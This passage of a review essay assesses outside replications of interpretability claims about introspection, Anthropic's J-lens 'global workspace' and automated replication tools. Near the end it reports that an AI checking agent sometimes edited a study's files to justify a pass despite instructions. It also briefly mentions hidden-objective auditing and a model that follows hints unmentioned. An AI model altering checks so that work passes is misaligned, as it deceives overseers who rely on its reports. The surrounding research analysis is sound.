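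Macar and colleagues regard this circuit as evidence against a simple yes-bias. Their results do count against the simplest version, in which the vectors happen to point toward "yes". For some pairs of concepts, for example, both the difference between the two vectors and its exact opposite triggered detection, which no single direction could explain. But many of the gates are active on negative answers to questions in general, so injections may be switching off a general tendency to say no. That would be close to the loss of confidence seen across the 14 models. Researchers could test this by measuring whether injections suppress the same gates while the model answers factual questions.

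### Injections that never happened

In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds a third kind of trial to separate them, a "gaslight" condition in which the prompt pushes the model toward a concept and the researchers inject nothing. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases.

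They conclude that the models respond to something unusual, not to interference with their activations. They also argue that a perfect score wouldn't establish introspection. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state. Nor does a judgement count as introspection just because it uses the model's activations, since every judgement a model makes does so, including whether a review is positive.

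Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight small models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) on a broader range of changes to their activations, attention heads and SAE features. He paired each altered run with an unaltered sham run. Over 11,216 pairs, the models' answers distinguished real changes from shams with an AUROC of about 0.5007, no better than guessing. A model he fine-tuned to report such changes scored almost 1 on the same test, so the test can detect this ability.

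The models' activations contained information about whether a run had been altered. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, a linear probe on the activations recognised altered runs with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence separated altered runs from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara had planned to compare each change with a random one that disrupted the output equally. *OWMI* (2026), his software page, reports that this matching succeeded for only one of the eight models. This doesn't affect the main result, since the random control is needed only if a model can tell a change from no change. A bigger limitation is that all eight models are much smaller than the 27B to 405B models in which others found detection, so the study is weak evidence about models of that size.

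### Three readings of a "yes"

One interpretation is that models have real but partial access to their own states. Lindsey's results on Claude fit this, as does the recovery of specific concepts after the steering had stopped. Llama's ability to locate an injected sentence is also hard to attribute to a bias toward answering yes. But nobody has found a representation that is about the model's own state, as Lindsey's fourth criterion requires. Anthropic's later work on a "global workspace" approaches this question differently, by looking for the representations that a model can report.

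A more modest reading is that models detect an anomaly without knowing what it is. The "apple" guesses support this reading, as do the different effects of priming and continued steering on detection and naming, and the separate layers for detection and naming in Gemma. The gaslight trials suggest that the anomaly needn't come from an injection. This reading is the best-supported account of the larger open models, and it is compatible with Lindsey's suggestion about the mechanism.

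The most sceptical reading is that the model answers yes because of answer bias. An injection makes the model less likely to give its default answer of no, and steering then supplies the concept's name. Zero false positives aren't evidence against this, since the bias appears only under injection. This explanation accounts well for Llama 3.1 8B and for the average over the 14 models. It doesn't easily explain why Qwen3 235B reports injected thoughts more often than it claims to have hands when the prompts have nearly the same wording.

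Nobody outside Anthropic can determine which interpretation is right for Claude. Lindsey's control counted yes answers, and deciding between the interpretations would require running the logit comparison, the gaslight trials and the question about a mismatched concept on Opus.

### Verdicts

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models sometimes notice an injected concept and name it (the headline) | Qualified | Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B did both, but they named the concept much less often than they reported an injection |
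| The reports aren't a general bias toward yes | Qualified | Closely worded controls leave a difference in Qwen3 235B at some layers, but factual questions shifted just as much in Llama 3.1 8B |
| The model represents its own state before reporting it | Not settled by these tests | Lindsey didn't claim to have shown this directly, and four open models confused prompts with injections |
| The most capable models do best | Not settled by these tests | Open models of different sizes also differ in training, and the studies used different criteria |

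The overall verdict is "qualified".

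## The global workspace inside Claude, tested on open models

In July 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied what Claude can report by looking for the activations that the model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reported that these activations are a small part of what Claude represents, and that the model also relies on them for multi-step reasoning.

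Gurnee and colleagues called this part a global workspace, after a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared space that all of these processes can read. The researchers claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

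### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activation as though it came from the last layer, works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, a model may store a concept along a direction that the final step doesn't recognise, so the logit lens returns noise. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the activation into the form that the last layer uses. For each layer ℓ the team computed a matrix

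J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much the last layer changes when the earlier activation changes slightly. The team averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, then read an activation h by

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

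W_U converts a final activation into one score per vocabulary token, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before W_U, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J_ℓ, the formula is the logit lens.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the final step takes the score for "spider" from the first and the score for "web" from the second. At a middle layer, the model stores the idea of a spider in the second number, and later layers halve it and move it to the first. For the activation (0, 4), the logit lens scores "web" 4 and "spider" 0. J turns (0, 4) into (2, 0), so the J-lens scores "spider" 2 and "web" 0.

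Each vocabulary token therefore has a direction at each layer, and adding that direction raises the chance, averaged over contexts, that the model will produce the token now or later. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of that word in one prompt. Including later tokens captures words the model has looked up but may not say immediately. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. The model looks up "basketball" as soon as it reads the name, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

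The team calls the space these directions describe the J-space. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so with enough directions one could rebuild almost any activation. The team therefore counted only the part of an activation that a few directions, usually no more than 25, could rebuild together. That part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations.

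In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers they are words for abstract concepts, such as "fake" while the model reads fabricated search results, and in the last few layers they are the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these three groups the sensory, workspace and motor layers.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, though that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. The team then measured how far the activation extended along the spider and ant directions, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

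This swap resembles the Texas and California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it needs no feature dictionary. On 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, it produced the answer matching the replacement in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the spider direction contains some of the answer "8", the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

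A further control tested whether the effect was specific to the J-space or would occur with any representation of the concept. Without using the lens, the team averaged activations over prompts that imply each intermediate concept, then split the resulting representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside carried only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28 percent, or 6 percent when the team also held the concept's J-space values at their normal level.

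Splitting the concept vectors from Lindsey's injection experiments in a similar way gave a sharper result. When Claude had to name something it was thinking of, such as a sport, swapping the J-space part of the vector put the new item among its five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the vector was swapped. Most of an injected "bread" vector may therefore have little to do with Claude's ability to report that it is thinking of bread.

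### What Claude does without it

Calling it a "workspace" also implies that some processing doesn't need it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one on the tokens of the question. Claude then said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern held across eight passages, a small sample.

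The team also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, except those for words that Claude was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on tasks such as judging sentiment or extracting an answer from a text barely dropped. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when Claude could write out its steps, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results that the model hasn't written down.

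### Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, to review the paper and gave him an advance draft. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens instead of 1,000 prompts. They wrote new test questions suited to the model's abilities.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
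|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying other text | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, both by reading activations and by swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
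| Two-step facts | Swapping the intermediate worked weakly, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda writes that he replicated the core claims. The table supports this more for reading and reporting concepts than for reasoning. The two-step facts are the closest equivalent of the spider prompt, and their result is ambiguous. For "the capital city of the country that makes champagne", a model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and reach Paris without first identifying France. Swapping the direction for France with another country's would then partly swap in the answer itself. Nanda doubts that this explains Claude's results, because of the control on timing, but he thinks his own questions contained too many pairs as closely related as France and Paris.

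He suggests that the rhyme and arithmetic tests may have failed because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is less capable. But Ma and Rui found that Qwen3 32B, an earlier model of similar size, doesn't use its rhyme information at the line break, so the rhyme result may instead reflect a real difference between Qwen and Claude. The arithmetic test may have failed because the J-lens can name only single tokens. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into digits, and in such a model no single direction stands for 21.

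He therefore bases his confidence in the finding less on the evidence from Qwen than on Anthropic's own interventions and his expectation that such a store must exist. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass needs to keep the 7 somewhere, and if many later steps might use it, storing it in a consistent direction is efficient. He says he already suspected this, so he needed little convincing. He was less sure of the paper's details about the space's structure, which he thought might not generalise between models, and he declined to judge whether the space resembles a global workspace.

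The Qwen work also produced a new result involving Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that each encode a whole phrase. Several that mean roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of verse. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. After the team steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda, who chose the printed examples by hand, calls the result preliminary and says it is hard to rule out that steering simply damaged the model.

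### Smaller models

Fitting a J-lens takes little compute. Nanda reports that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand, and that his team fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight processors. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced lenses for 12 open models on Neuronpedia by 10 July, and others have published lenses for Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and larger Qwen models.

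*JLence* (2026), a code repository, reimplements the method on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its developer worked from a blog post about the method and counted five of six headline findings as reproduced. That count is generous, because one of the five is that the code passes its correctness checks, and another, which the developer calls anecdotal, concerns the models' answers to questions such as what they fear.

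The other three are more informative. When Gemma 2 9B was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was at the top of the J-lens by layer 25, with "France" close behind. "Paris" reached the top of the logit lens six layers later. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the J-lens also matched the model's next token more often than the logit lens did, though in the 1.5B model the logit lens did as well or better.

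The strongest test was an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in Claude, and one swap could change its answers about capital, language and continent. Across various concepts, though, this succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. In the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the swap gave Beijing a probability of 0.42 as the capital and Asia 0.96 as the continent. But the developer also asked about Germany as a control, where the answers shouldn't have changed, and Gemma gave Beijing a probability of 0.72 as the German capital. In that model the swap seems to have turned any European country into China. Qwen2.5 7B passed this control and the 1.5B model failed it, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

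The finding that the J-space matters for reasoning but not for automatic processing didn't reproduce. When the developer swapped Spanish for French, the open models named the wrong language, as Claude had, but they also continued the passage in French. The tests may differ, because Anthropic applied its swap only to the question tokens. A swap that also covered the text being written would push every new word toward French.

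The developer then removed J-space directions from the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B and, for comparison, an equally large random set.

| Removed from Gemma 2 9B | Loss on multi-step reasoning | Loss on automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
| J-space directions | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The developer concluded that the effect isn't selective, since removing random directions hurt reasoning almost as much as removing the J-space. But removing the J-space hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions hurt automatic abilities more, which gives some support to Anthropic's claim. On the two Qwen models, a method closer to Anthropic's left reasoning intact. Overall, the results are inconclusive.

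The J-lens did worse in an amateur test on older models. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the next token the model itself would choose. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, and also on tokens up to five places ahead. Refitting the J-lens on more data didn't help. But Anthropic recommends the J-lens for revealing steps that never reach the output, not for predicting the output. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a reason to avoid the J-lens on small, old models, but it is weak evidence about Claude.

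### Hoel's objections

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), an essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel argues that a J-space defined by what a model is disposed to say will naturally contain what the model can report. In his view, a theory that equates consciousness with reportability can't be falsified, because its predictions and the reports that would test them come from the same source. He adds that Anthropic itself found that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model is about to say, captured much of the same structure.

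This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the J-space as a test for consciousness, but it is less damaging to the finding about reasoning. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning, but Anthropic's experiments include a case where information guides behaviour without entering the J-space. Claude tracks the length of a line of text to break it at the right place, and no number appears in the lens while it does so. When the question asks for the count, numbers appear, and swapping them changed an answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore use information that it hasn't put into reportable form, so the experiments could have found that two-step reasoning bypasses the reportable part instead of running through it.

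Hoel's other objection concerns layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared every pair of layers by the pattern of similarities among their J-lens directions. Two layers count as more alike if, for instance, France is close to China and far from "spider" in both. In Sonnet 4.5 this produced three blocks, which match the sensory, workspace and motor layers. Hoel shows the same kind of analysis for a range of open models and sees no sharp three-part structure. Someone at the AI company Prime Intellect ran it, apparently with Anthropic's released code. Hoel stresses that the analysis is early, isn't his own and isn't an exact replication.

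Other evidence supports this. The Qwen model Nanda tested had four or five overlapping bands instead of three clean blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that some models change more gradually and that its choice of layers made the transitions in its figure look sharper than they were. *JLence* reported three zones, but it measured how often the lens's top token matched the model's prediction. This match rate has to reach 100 percent at the last layer of any model, so a late jump is weak evidence of a separate motor stage.

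The sharp boundaries therefore seem to be specific to Sonnet 4.5 or to result from how Anthropic sampled its layers. The swaps don't depend on them, since a model can hold an intermediate result in its middle layers even if one band changes gradually into the next.

### Working memory or global workspace

Anthropic published the invited reviews together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of them Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who work on AI consciousness and welfare, separate three claims of increasing strength:

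- Privileged set: some of a model's representations are available for report, flexible reasoning and control.
- Privileged stream: these representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
- Global workspace in the sense of the theory: the stream also connects specialised modules, has a limited capacity, sends its contents to all the modules, and influences what enters next.

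Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set. They also see signs of a stream, such as attention heads that preferentially copy J-space directions from one token to another, but consider these signs inconclusive. The scores for those heads are averages, and the lens picks out influential directions by design, so wide influence is partly to be expected. Some accessible representations could serve arithmetic and others creative writing, with little connection between them. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of modules.

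The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, were more enthusiastic and called the work a landmark, but they also listed differences from the brain. A transformer has no loops that sustain a thought within one pass, and 25 active directions is far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind. A later analysis, however, put the number of distinct ideas at about six.

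They also asked for evidence of ignition, the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. Anthropic then fed Claude inputs that blended two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, they switched sharply between the two countries. Hoel replies that a model given an ambiguous input eventually has to settle on one reading.

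The three replications on open models mainly concern the privileged set. None tested the capacity limit, the copying heads or the switch between blended inputs. Nanda's term, "working memory", is a better description of what outsiders have checked than "global workspace".

### Natural language autoencoders

The J-lens describes an activation with single words. Two months earlier, in May 2026, Anthropic had introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. Like SAEs, NLAs learn to rebuild activations, but from text instead of a few active features. Their sentences are easier to read than a ranked list of tokens, but errors in them are harder to spot. A fluent sentence can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still mislead readers about what the activation does.

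Lin and Chanin announced an open NLA, trained by Andy Xu, for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, so outsiders can now compare its descriptions with other measurements. Nanda considers NLAs a decent technique but isn't fully convinced that they can detect when a model suspects it is being tested. He gives only modest weight to cases where an NLA and the J-lens agree, since both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space and could be wrong together. When Anthropic gave an automated auditor each tool in turn, the J-lens did about as well as NLAs in some settings. Nanda wasn't sure of the correct answers in that comparison, because his trust in them depended on his trust in NLAs.

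A commenter on Nanda's review reported testing related tools on a Qwen2.5 7B model known to follow hints without mentioning them, trying to detect this behavior from the model's activations. On new data, the J-lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based only on the words in the transcript. This lead was smaller than the commenter had required in advance. Models that the commenter had trained to describe activations in words did worse, giving the same output every time on unfamiliar data. These weren't Anthropic's NLAs, so their failure raises concerns about the approach but doesn't establish how well Anthropic's version works.

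### Verdicts

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for words a model is ready to say also carry its reports and reasoning steps (the headline) | Qualified | Swaps changed reports and cross-language answers in Qwen 3.6 27B, but rhyme and arithmetic failed and the two-step test was ambiguous |
| The J-lens finds more than the logit lens | Qualified | It found concepts earlier in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, but lost on GPT-2 |
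| Automatic processing doesn't need the J-space | Not settled by these tests | Swaps changed the language of the text in models up to 9B, and the removal experiments gave mixed results |
| Layers divide into sensory, workspace and motor | Qualified | Nanda found similar but less clean blocks, and an early analysis of other open models found no sharp division |
| The J-space is a global workspace in the theory's sense | Not settled by these tests | The replications didn't measure capacity, broadcast or entry |
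| NLA descriptions are accurate | Not settled by these tests | The outside test used other tools of the same kind |

The overall verdict on the workspace claim is "qualified".

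## Who does the checking and what limits it

A Google DeepMind researcher invited by Anthropic, a developer working from a blog post, and an amateur with two old models tested the global workspace claim. A similar mix of people checked the other claims, as did universities and Anthropic itself. The best-equipped checks tend to be the least independent, because the people closest to the original work usually have the most computing power.

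### Ties between the checkers and the claims

Anthropic's staff and fellows did much of the follow-up work on Anthropic's claims. The joint replication by Lindsey and colleagues has 18 authors from five organisations, including Ameisen and Lindsey, the first authors on the two original circuit papers. Ameisen also co-wrote the section on whether the findings held up, with Owen Lewis and with Hanna, who had written circuit-tracer as an Anthropic fellow. Original authors also helped build the open copy of the auditing-game model and trace the introspection circuit in Gemma 3 27B. Their involvement makes mistakes in the method less likely, but it gives people with a stake in the result a say in which experiments to run.

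Rival developers have the resources to run similar experiments and less reason to defend the claim, but they are less independent of each other than their company names suggest. Callum McDougall led the work on Gemma Scope 2 at Google. He is also an author of Anthropic's circuit papers, according to the reference lists of *CLT-Forge* and his team's Gemma Scope 2 paper. He is an author of Maar and colleagues' rhyme study too, so that study isn't a fully independent check. The verdict on rhyme planning doesn't change, because Ma and Rui found the same effect in Gemma 3 27B.

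Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an author of checks on at least four of the eight claims: steering and detection, circuits, rhyme planning, and the workspace. He also worked on both Gemma Scope releases, which many other checks use. A blind spot in his team could therefore affect several verdicts at once. Favouritism is less of a concern, because he has published unwelcome results, including some about his own team's SAEs.

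University groups such as Ma and Rui at Stanford, or Vetter and colleagues at Bonn, have fewer ties to the developers but rely on them for models and often for dictionaries. They also have to write or borrow training code, since Anthropic hasn't released its own. The universities and research institutes behind *CLT-Forge* paid for it with public money from Germany and Canada and philanthropic grants.

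Independent researchers and hobbyists have the fewest ties to developers and the least money. One of them tested Llama 3.1 405B for introspection using two concepts, whereas Lederman and Mahowald used 821.

### The price of a dictionary

A check that needs only probes or activation patching takes little more compute than running the model. Training a dictionary takes more. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a typical single-layer transcoder takes about 3 hours to train on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. Five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours in total. Training runs and searches for good settings on a single layer took about 300 hours. A university group can often afford this much GPU time. An outsider who skips the search saves most of it, but if the check then fails, a poor dictionary may be the reason.

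Cross-layer transcoders are much harder to train. Each feature needs a separate decoder, the set of weights with which it writes, for its own layer and every later one. For a model with L layers, that makes

decoders = L(L + 1) / 2

for each set of features, while single-layer transcoders need only L. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so it needs 136 decoders instead of 16. *CLT-Forge* describes a transcoder for this model with 65,536 features per layer. Each feature writes 2,048 numbers to each layer it reaches, so the decoders contain about 18 billion parameters, roughly 15 times as many as the model itself.

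Training takes still more memory. Lindsey and colleagues found that each weight can be stored in 16 bits, but that the optimizer's two running averages per parameter usually need 32 bits each. For the Llama transcoder, the total is about 180 gigabytes, which is more than fits on two Nvidia H100 processors. The *CLT-Forge* team trained it in 17 hours on eight H100s. A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, would need 1,953 decoders, each larger than the Llama transcoder's. This is probably why McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

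Researchers may also have to store the activations that a dictionary learns from. Lindsey and colleagues put this at more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens of a 1B Llama model. The figure matches a simple calculation with 16 layers, an input and an output for each MLP, 2,048 numbers in each, and 2 bytes per number:

10⁹ × 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 terabytes

*CLT-Forge* uses rounding and compression to shrink these files by a factor of up to 3.6, which introduces a 12.5 percent reconstruction error. Outsiders can also compute activations during training and keep only a small buffer. This makes the data harder to shuffle, but Lindsey and colleagues found that training without shuffling had little effect on final quality.

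According to Google DeepMind's announcement, Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The storage is some 850 times the Llama figure. Most outside checks on Gemma were possible only because Google had already paid for the dictionaries.

### How far the dictionaries reach

For the largest open models, the released dictionaries cover one layer. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Because few independent researchers can run R1, Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* includes databases of the texts that most activate each feature. Outsiders can see which texts activate a feature, but most can't use it to steer the model.

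Individuals sometimes fill gaps in the available feature dictionaries. In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger announced SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Only 50 of the 43,008 features in each layer come with labels, so a checker interested in a particular concept would probably have to search for the matching feature.

| Open model | Parameters | Released dictionaries | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
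| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | SAEs and transcoders at all 62 layers; up to about 256,000 features, or 1 million at four layers | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | SAEs at all 60 layers; 43,008 features each | Kruger |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35 billion, of which only some are used for each token | SAEs at all 40 layers, residual stream only; 32,000 or 128,000 features | Qwen Team |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | SAE at layer 50 | Goodfire |
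| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Two SAEs, at layer 37 according to the release's name | Goodfire |

Collecting activations from even one layer of a very large model takes a lot of storage and computing power. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes doing this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, over 3 billion tokens. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes. The work would have taken about a year at 100 tokens per second, compared with 28 hours at 30,000 tokens per second, but the faster rate requires specialised software and many processors.

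Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of the models in their claims, so outsiders can't state the gap in parameters between those models and the released ones. Dictionary sizes are easier to compare. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, nearly 60 times as many as the largest in Gemma Scope 2.

Coverage also limits which questions outsiders can investigate. None of these releases covers Qwen3 235B or Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models in which researchers found signs of introspection. The detailed study of the mechanism used Gemma 3 27B, which has transcoders, and the larger models may work differently. The SAE tests on the auditing-game copy and in AuditBench relied on Goodfire's SAE for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. If a planted behaviour is easier to read at another layer, those tests would have missed it.

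### Which claims get checked

Outsiders tend to check claims that are famous and easy to test. At least six papers have examined rhyme planning, and a basic test needs only a few couplets, a model that can rhyme and a way to change its activations. Testing the claim that blind auditors can find a hidden objective would take a new model and several teams, and no outside group has repeated the experiment.

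Released code helps only people who can afford to use it. *CLT-Forge*, written a year after Anthropic introduced its method, described the published applications of cross-layer transcoders as limited and named two, the "greater-than" study of GPT-2 and an analysis of how models handle several languages.

Failed checks often appear in less formal places than successful ones. Smith and colleagues published Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs as a post, and the test of whether the J-lens detects unmentioned hints appeared as a comment on Nanda's review. Posting is fast and lets others reply, as Marks did in defence of dictionaries, but nobody has to review a post before it appears, and a search of the formal literature may miss it.

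No one knows how many failures go unreported, but even a modest number would matter. In the earlier illustration with a capable open model and a strict criterion, one success raised confidence in a claim from 60 to 88 percent. Suppose ten teams test the claim independently and readers hear only about the successes. If the claim is false, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one team succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it is true, at least one success is almost certain. A reader who knows how many teams tried, but hears only that at least one succeeded, should be about 70 percent confident in the claim.

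### A shared record of replications

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose, as a partial remedy, a public platform where researchers could post critiques, replications, and negative or partial results that don't fit into papers, and revise them at any time. Experts would turn the good practices that emerge into guidelines, and another system would record which arguments each claim depends on. For example, when Jacopin issued a July correction to his April paper on rhyme planning, researchers could have used such a record to find any later claims that relied on the original version.

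Lan and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results incomparable. The dispute over rhyme planning is similar. Lan and colleagues' proposal is a position paper with early examples, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether researchers would contribute or who would do the reviewing.

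In April 2026 Lin and colleagues opened Neuronpedia's Interpretability Explorer, an index to which anyone can add papers, tools and replications. They wrote that building such tools is now "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", but that the results are hard to find.

They also featured MechInterp-Replication, a harness by Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability research. A user tells an AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which paper to replicate and on which model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results. The harness works on a MacBook. The first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues hoped that future versions would also produce code that others can re-run, cover larger models, and compare the agent's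 replications with human ones. Until someone makes that comparison, it is hard to know how far to trust the harness's results.

### MechEvalAgent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of automated checking in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude Code to run a study's code and compare the results with the study's written account. It checks whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether a fresh run gives the same results, and whether the findings extend to a new model, new data or a related task.

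The team tried it on 30 interpretability studies. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half as replications of published work and half in answer to open-ended questions, and people had written the other ten. More than 90 percent failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check. These rates don't describe the published literature, because two thirds of the studies came from AI agents. The rule was also strict, since a study had to pass a check in all three runs to be counted as passing it.

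Many of the failures were ordinary software problems, such as missing packages, but some affected the findings. One AI-written study reported a correlation of 0.66, but the fresh run gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. In a study by human researchers, the code for some of the paper's experiments was missing.

Three of the researchers also checked the studies by hand, one person per study, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80 percent of the checks. When the system couldn't run code, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the human checkers found and reported 51 more that they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour to check an AI-written study and about an hour for a human-written one, while people averaged 2.2 hours. The human checkers also wrote the paper, so an outside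 panel might have judged the system less favorably.

MechEvalAgent and the experts disagreed most about reproducibility and generalisation. When testing whether a finding held on another model, MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether the early layers did a similar job, which the experts considered insufficient. It is therefore less reliable at judging whether findings hold on other models, the question that matters most for claims about closed models. In early runs it also sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, but stricter prompts nearly eliminated this.

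An automated replication may show that the code works without showing that the interpretation is right. For example, an agent could re-run the persona experiments and get the same rates of misaligned answers, but it would still be unclear whether the feature represents a character or just hostile speech. Bai and colleagues partly accept this limit. They propose that automated systems check whether code runs and results match, and that people judge novelty and framing. They note that the 20 failures only humans found involved interpretation and scope. They claim that a failed check reveals a concrete weakness, but not that a pass guarantees quality.

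Their system goes somewhat beyond the code. It flagged an AI-written study that claimed strong support for a circuit even though the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the AI that wrote it had memorised the published conclusion. The same could happen when a coding agent replicates a well-known paper through Goldfine's harness. Checks of this kind can catch a conclusion that contradicts its own numbers, but choosing between two explanations that fit the same numbers requires a new experiment that someone has to devise.
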